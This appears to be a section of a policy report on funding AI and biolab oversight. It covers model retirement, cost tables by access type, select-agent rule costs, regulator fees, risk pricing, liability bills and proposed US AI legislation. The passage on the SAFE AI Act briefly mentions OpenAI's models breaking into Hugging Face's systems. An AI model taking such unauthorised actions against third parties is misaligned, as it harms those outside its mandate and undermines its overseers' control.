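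Retiring a model hurts people who need it to stay available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its programming model. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and nobody could have repeated their experiments without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers who applied. A hospital faces a similar problem if it has spent months checking that one version of a model is safe for its patients.

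Contracts with a year's notice would solve much of the hospital's problem. For researchers, a developer could deposit retired models with a public archive that runs them on request without releasing the weights. This would keep old experiments repeatable, but somebody would have to pay for the chips.

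## Who pays for oversight

An archive of retired models is one of many safeguards that somebody has to fund. Overseeing AI involves four main costs: testing a model before release, checking who its users are, monitoring what they do with it, and repairing any harm. Who pays for each depends partly on the form of access.

| Cost | Hosted access | Vetted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer, and taxpayers if a government institute tests too | Same | Same, if anyone tests |
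| Checking users | Developer, mostly through cheap automatic checks | Developer, applicants and their institutions | Nobody |
| Monitoring use | Developer, and users whose harmless requests get blocked | Developer and the user's institution | Companies that host the model for others; nobody on private machines |
| Repairing harm | Victims and taxpayers, unless a court makes someone else pay | Same | Same, with less chance of finding who was responsible |

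Developers can pass some of these costs on through higher prices, so customers often pay in the end.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. If a provider hosts the model, it has already paid for staff who investigate alerts and classifiers that might stop him, and its records could help the police. If he runs open weights on his own machine, the developer pays nothing for monitoring. The hospital has to notice the intrusion itself, hire specialists to clean up, and postpone operations. Patients and taxpayers bear much of that cost.

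Open release can save a developer money while raising total costs. Suppose it saves the developer $20 million a year in monitoring but leads 50,000 organisations to spend an extra $1,000 each on defence (invented figures). Defenders then pay $50 million, and the developer has no financial reason to take that into account. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The extra spending would be much smaller if attackers already had a similar open model. Open models also have external benefits, such as cheaper AI for everyone, so a developer that ignores effects on others could release too little as well as too much.

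### Upkeep and inspection of laboratories

American funding for civilian biodefence rose from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008, according to *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Gottron and Shea, 2009), a report for Congress. Federal agencies, universities and companies added laboratories. One large grant pays for a building, but upkeep and inspection need funding every year for decades.

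The Australian Animal Health Laboratory shows how much upkeep can cost. It opened in 1985 and cost 200 million Australian dollars to build. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) reports that, at the time of the workshop it summarises, the laboratory had 60 full-time engineers and spent $6.8 million a year on maintenance and running costs. At that rate, ignoring inflation, upkeep matches the original building cost after about 29 years. The laboratory had also just finished a $25 million upgrade of its controls. Only about 100 of its 15,000 square metres were BSL-4 laboratory space, so most of this money paid for other parts of the site.

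A laboratory can cost a lot even if nobody uses it as planned. Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases built a BSL-4 laboratory in the early 1980s, but as of 2012 it had never operated at that level because of local opposition. The institute still had to maintain it.

Upkeep is harder in poorer and more remote places. The BSL-4 laboratory in Gabon makes its own liquid nitrogen and dry ice, keeps two generators so its freezers never lose power, and houses every visiting scientist. Its representative at the workshop credited the laboratory's success partly to fairly secure funding and a stable government, which many countries lack.

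One workshop participant pointed out that it is also difficult to write rules and train inspectors where there are only a few facilities. A country with one laboratory needs much of the same expertise as a country with ten, so it pays far more per laboratory, which is a heavy burden for the countries now planning their first.

### What security rules cost American research

The American rules on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins, give the best evidence of what oversight can cost research. Dias and colleagues compared research funding with the number of papers published before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures:

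| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not a select agent | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research was getting more expensive even without the rules, as the *Klebsiella* row shows. Allowing for that, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of these increases. Morse notes that the study did not account for the type of research, and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work in a dish. Funding also grew so quickly that some of it probably went to equipment and training that would produce papers only later.

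Surveys and interviews show more clearly that the rules took money and time from science. About 40% of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 had used research funds for required security upgrades. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some scientists said the paperwork made their work take twice as long. An Army virologist told Grant that she got access to a BSL-4 laboratory in about a month in 1998, but that newcomers later needed six to nine months just to enter a containment laboratory. Background investigations alone can take from three months to two years, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012), so a researcher on a two-year contract could easily spend a third of it waiting.

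About 200 institutions gave away or destroyed their select agents rather than register. That may have ended some useful research, but it also left fewer places from which someone could steal a pathogen. Despite the cost of the rules, government inspectors found that 11 of the 15 universities they examined had broken some of them. Still, 93% of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these agents, so their complaint was mostly about how the rules worked and who paid for them.

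### Regulators that charge fees

A regulator can get steadier funding by charging the companies it oversees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way. Companies pay an annual fee for each operating power reactor, recently about $5 million, and pay by the hour for staff to review their applications. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992. It now charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of its work on human medicines.

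If AI regulators charged similar fees, their budgets could grow with the industry, unlike the budgets for laboratory oversight, which didn't keep up as laboratories multiplied. But a regulator could come to depend on the companies it regulates. Drug companies accepted fees in return for review deadlines, and the FDA hired more reviewers and worked considerably faster. However, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the terms with the industry. Losing the fees would be a disaster for the agency, so it has a reason to keep companies reasonably happy.

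Fees threaten a regulator's independence less when companies can't choose their regulator or refuse to pay. Nuclear operators can do neither. By contrast, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. A stricter agency could have lost the business to a rival, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that soon failed.

### Adding the risk to the price

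Fees can pay for inspectors but not for the damage a pandemic would cause. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes adding the expected cost of a disaster to the cost of risky research. Its main example is research like the H5N1 experiments. An official American study had quantified the risks of such work but described the benefits only in words, which made the two hard to compare. Under the proposal, risk experts would put a price on the danger and add it to the cost of the grant. Scientists would then judge, as they do now, whether the research was worth its cost.

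Suppose a project has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so that would be the premium before the insurer's costs and profit. A project that otherwise costs $2 million a year would cost $102 million, and a funder would almost certainly reject it. If the chance were one in a million, the premium would be $1 million and the funder might well approve it. Laboratories would also have a financial reason to improve safety, because halving the 1-in-10,000 risk would save $50 million a year.

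Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to collect the money. Governments could make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge for it directly. The charge works better for deliberate misuse, because nobody has to trace an attack to a particular paper before the money is available. For the same reason, it seems better suited to open-weight models.

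Either approach would make research look more expensive, although the public already bears the risk without charging for it. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from Pirbright in 2007, governments paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could increase research budgets to offset the new charge. They also warn that laboratories might hide accidents if reporting one raised their premiums, so a law might have to forbid such increases. AI companies would have the same reason to hide near misses.

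### Why insurers and courts struggle

Farquhar and colleagues write that insurers have stayed out of the market partly because even the largest could not survive paying for a global pandemic. An insurer collecting $100 million a year would need 10,000 years to save $1 trillion, and the disaster could happen in the first year. The risk is also hard to estimate because there are only a handful of AI developers to insure and no past catastrophe to study, whereas a company that insures a million cars can predict the number of crashes quite well.

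The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable, meaning that they must pay for an accident even if nobody was careless. It also required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. In its later form, the law makes the industry cover more than $10 billion beyond that insurance through a shared pool, but operators don't have to set the money aside, and the public bears any larger loss. The pool would cover about 1% of a $1 trillion disaster. *Oversight Without Obstruction* cites a government estimate that a large American outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease could cost $30 billion, which is also more than the pool would cover.

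Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest in normal years but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, so the money is available before anyone needs it.

Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, its expected loss is at most $100,000 a year, a thousandth of the expected harm to the public. Fear of being sued therefore gives the developer far too little reason to be careful.

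Victims also have to prove who was responsible. After the Pirbright leak, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so they could not seek damages, even though investigators knew which site the virus came from. Someone harmed by a misused AI model might have to show which model the attacker used and that the model made a difference. That would be hardest with open-weight models, whose developers could also blame whoever removed the safeguards.

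The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a model bill that developers also use contracts to shift liability to the companies that build products on their models. A separate bill by the institute would make frontier developers strictly liable and cancel contracts that force others to cover the developers' losses. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they would still have to connect the harm to a model. Strict liability could also stop American companies from releasing open weights while doing little to foreign developers whose assets American courts can't reach.

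*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered. In return, these developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers would pay more for prevention, and victims would lose one possible source of compensation. The public could still gain if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits, but victims of harm it failed to prevent would need help from another source, probably the taxpayer.

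### What AI oversight costs now

Governments started with small budgets for testing AI. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute now called CAISI. The largest American technology companies will spend $10 million on computing clusters about every eight minutes in 2026. A draft bill from June would have established CAISI in law and funded it, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

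Underfunding an oversight agency can weaken even a strict rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time, and a later government could make it ineffective by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

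Companies publish little about what they spend on safeguards. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. This puts Anthropic at a cost disadvantage to a company that hosts an open model without filters.

The cost of other safeguards can be estimated from the work involved. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data took less than 1% of the computing. At that rate, filtering would cost under $1 million for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost roughly $100 million to train at cloud prices. The large laboratory trial that would best measure biological uplift needs about 150,000 hours of participants' time. At $20 an hour, their pay would come to $3 million, before staff and equipment. Both costs are small for a frontier developer, but the trial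 would be far too expensive for most university groups.

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A company without a suitable quality management system might also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These figures are for products such as software that sorts job applications. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the estimates are of little use for predicting the cost of testing a frontier model.

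### The SAFE AI Act draft and its rivals

The most ambitious American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the only bipartisan bill among the three main ones before Congress, though it has just one Republican backer. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

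Taxpayers would pay for those evaluators unless Congress added a fee. There is a precedent at the NRC, which keeps inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and bills the plants for their time. It also moves inspectors to a different plant after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators might need the same rule, especially if they hope to work later for the company they evaluate.

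The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it had been law in July 2026, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its costs from OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. But a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the attack, so this provision might not help the hospital. The CLAIM Act, a separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

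Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, so an ability that appeared in a closed model when the law passed could be freely available long before the evaluators started work.

The other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to do the testing. So does a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided that payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Developers therefore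 couldn't pay only for good reports, but they could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. A regulator could solve this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into.

Some developers may have to pay for external safety audits before Congress passes any legislation. The SI Force, a White House group, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

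### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

Suppose every developer has to spend $2 million a year on testing, reports and legal advice. The table compares that with a levy of 0.1% of revenue.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Fixed cost of $2 million, as a share of revenue | Levy of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | $20,000 |
| $200 million | 1% | $200,000 |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | $2 million |
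| $20 billion | 0.01% | $20 million |

The fixed cost of oversight could wipe out the smallest company's profit but barely affect the largest company's. A large company might even welcome an expensive rule that kept competitors out. This is a problem for anyone who wants oversight but also worries about a few companies controlling AI.

Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties. Under an earlier American draft, large developers would have needed audits twice a year. Smaller ones would have had to publish a report with each release and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and would have been liable for knowingly false statements. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* broadly approves of this approach, but points out that a company that has raised a lot of money but has no revenue could count as small. Its example is Safe Superintelligence,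 founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger because a university group with no sales can train a biological model that deserves more testing than a popular chatbot. A fee based on risk would depend on what the model can do and how the developer plans to release it. The reasoning of Farquhar and colleagues implies that the fee for a dangerous model should be higher if the release is open than if it is hosted, because the developer can't step in after an open release. But such a fee could stop a university from publishing useful work. The FDA waives its application fee for a small company's first drug, and an AI regulator could similarly waive the fee for models that pass a cheap first round of tests.

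No American fee would reach every developer. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and their developers have little reason to pay for American testing. The United States could charge American cloud companies that host those models, but not someone who runs the weights on a private machine. Taxpayers will therefore have to pay for some testing and defence however the fees are designed. This is a reasonable use of taxes because better disease surveillance or hospital security also protects people from threats unrelated to AI.

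### Sharing the cost of testing and vetting

Public testing would help small developers most. There are only about five frontier developers in the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. One well-equipped public laboratory could also run expensive biological trials that each company would otherwise have to repeat. A levy on revenue could fund the laboratory, so that large developers paid most of the cost and small ones could still get their models tested.

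A shared vetting service could save money in a similar way. Suppose 10,000 researchers each apply to four AI companies, and each application takes the researcher two hours and costs the company $50 to check (again, invented figures). Separate checks would cost the companies $2 million and take researchers 80,000 hours. If one service checked each person once, the totals would fall to $500,000 and 20,000 hours. But an attacker who fooled the service could get into all four companies' models. A wrong refusal could also shut a legitimate researcher out of all of them, so applicants would need a quick appeal to someone who hadn't made the first decision.

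Donors could pay for oversight in poorer countries when they pay for the equipment. The chips for a cluster of 1,000 H100s cost about $25 million. Three people to review projects and keep records might cost $120,000 a year at local salaries of $40,000 each, so ten years of their work would add about 5% to the price of the chips. A donor could put that money in a separate account and release part of it each year after an inspection. If the grant covers only the chips, the recipient has to pay for both the reviewers and the electricity, which would be roughly $1.1 million a year for the servers at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, without cooling. When money runs short, the recipient will probably cut the reviewers first, because the cluster can run without them.
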